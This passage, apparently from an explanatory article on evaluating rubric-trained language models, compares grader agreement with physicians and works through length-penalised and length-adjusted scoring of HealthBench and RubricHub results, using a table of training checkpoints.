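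The reference graders also agree closely with one another. In the earlier test on RubricHub prompts, each matched the majority view of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. That figure is not directly comparable with macro-F1, and the test used different answers, but it suggests that the graders share some judgements that experts would not. If so, they provide less evidence than three independent graders would.

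In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had scored 0.71 on the same test. A model can score higher than the average physician if its verdicts are closer to the consensus than a typical physician's.

These checks support the pass-or-fail verdicts, but Mahmoud and colleagues' main result depends on ratings from 1 to 7 made without a rubric. The expert labels do not cover those ratings, and they apply to answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by models trained on rubrics. Neither team had experts directly compare answers from the trained and untrained models. That comparison would add the most to the evidence, especially where the model graders disagree.

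### Adjusting scores for length

Some evaluators try to correct for length within the score. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, OpenAI's recent HealthBench evaluations penalise longer answers. The paper cites two sources from April 2026: the GPT-5.5 system card and HealthBench Professional, a benchmark based on clinicians' real chats.

A simple linear penalty, which is an illustration and not OpenAI's formula, has this form:

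$$S_{\text{adj}}=S-\lambda\,\frac{L-L_0}{1000}$$

*S* is the original score, *L* the average length in characters, *L*<sub>0</sub> a reference length and λ the penalty per 1,000 extra characters. The table applies it to the HealthBench scores that Mahmoud and colleagues recorded during training, with the base model's length as the reference:

| Checkpoint | Length | No penalty | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.10 |
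|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2,067 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Step 125 | 2,859 | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
| Step 375 | 3,400 | 0.314 | 0.274 | 0.221 | 0.181 |
| Final | 3,444 | 0.308 | 0.267 | 0.212 | 0.170 |

With a small penalty, training still looks clearly beneficial. At 0.07, the final model's gain disappears, and at 0.10 the base model is best. The graders without a rubric slightly preferred the base model overall, so a penalty just above 0.07 would have matched their preference.

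The penalty at which the final model's gain in coverage disappears depends on the prompts and the scoring formula. On the RubricHub medical prompts, the gain disappears at 0.037, because the model's answers grew much more than on HealthBench. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore rank the base model higher on RubricHub but the final model higher on HealthBench. If HealthBench scores also give credit for avoided penalties, the gain there disappears at 0.047.

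Another method estimates the effect of length from many comparisons. In its simplest form, the probability *p* that a model wins depends on the difference in length, *d*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,d$$

The adjusted win rate is the value of *p* when *d* is zero. If a language model wins 60% of comparisons and its extra length adds 0.6 to the left-hand side, its adjusted win rate is 45%. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval results mentioned earlier use a more elaborate version of this method. The method needs no hand-chosen penalty, but it estimates how the language model would do with answers of a length it does not usually write.

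The best argument for adjusting scores for length is that both rubrics and graders can favour long answers. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy criteria that reward content, and some graders seem to give higher scores for length itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit in one run lowered coverage by 2.8 points when Doubao-lite graded the answers but by only 0.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Adjusting also accounts for the extra text users have to read.

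However, length is only a rough substitute for conciseness, because a length penalty applies equally to a necessary warning and a repetition of the same length. An adjusted score can also reward shortening that barely improves the answers. Across three runs with the weighted sum, halving the length limit shortened answers by 4,900 characters and lowered coverage by only 1.7 points. Almost any length penalty would therefore rank the shorter answers higher, even though they were hardly more appropriate, as described earlier.

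An adjusted score is therefore most useful when reported with the original score and the average length. If a developer reports only the adjusted score, readers cannot tell whether a model improved its answers or only shortened them, and they cannot apply a different penalty.
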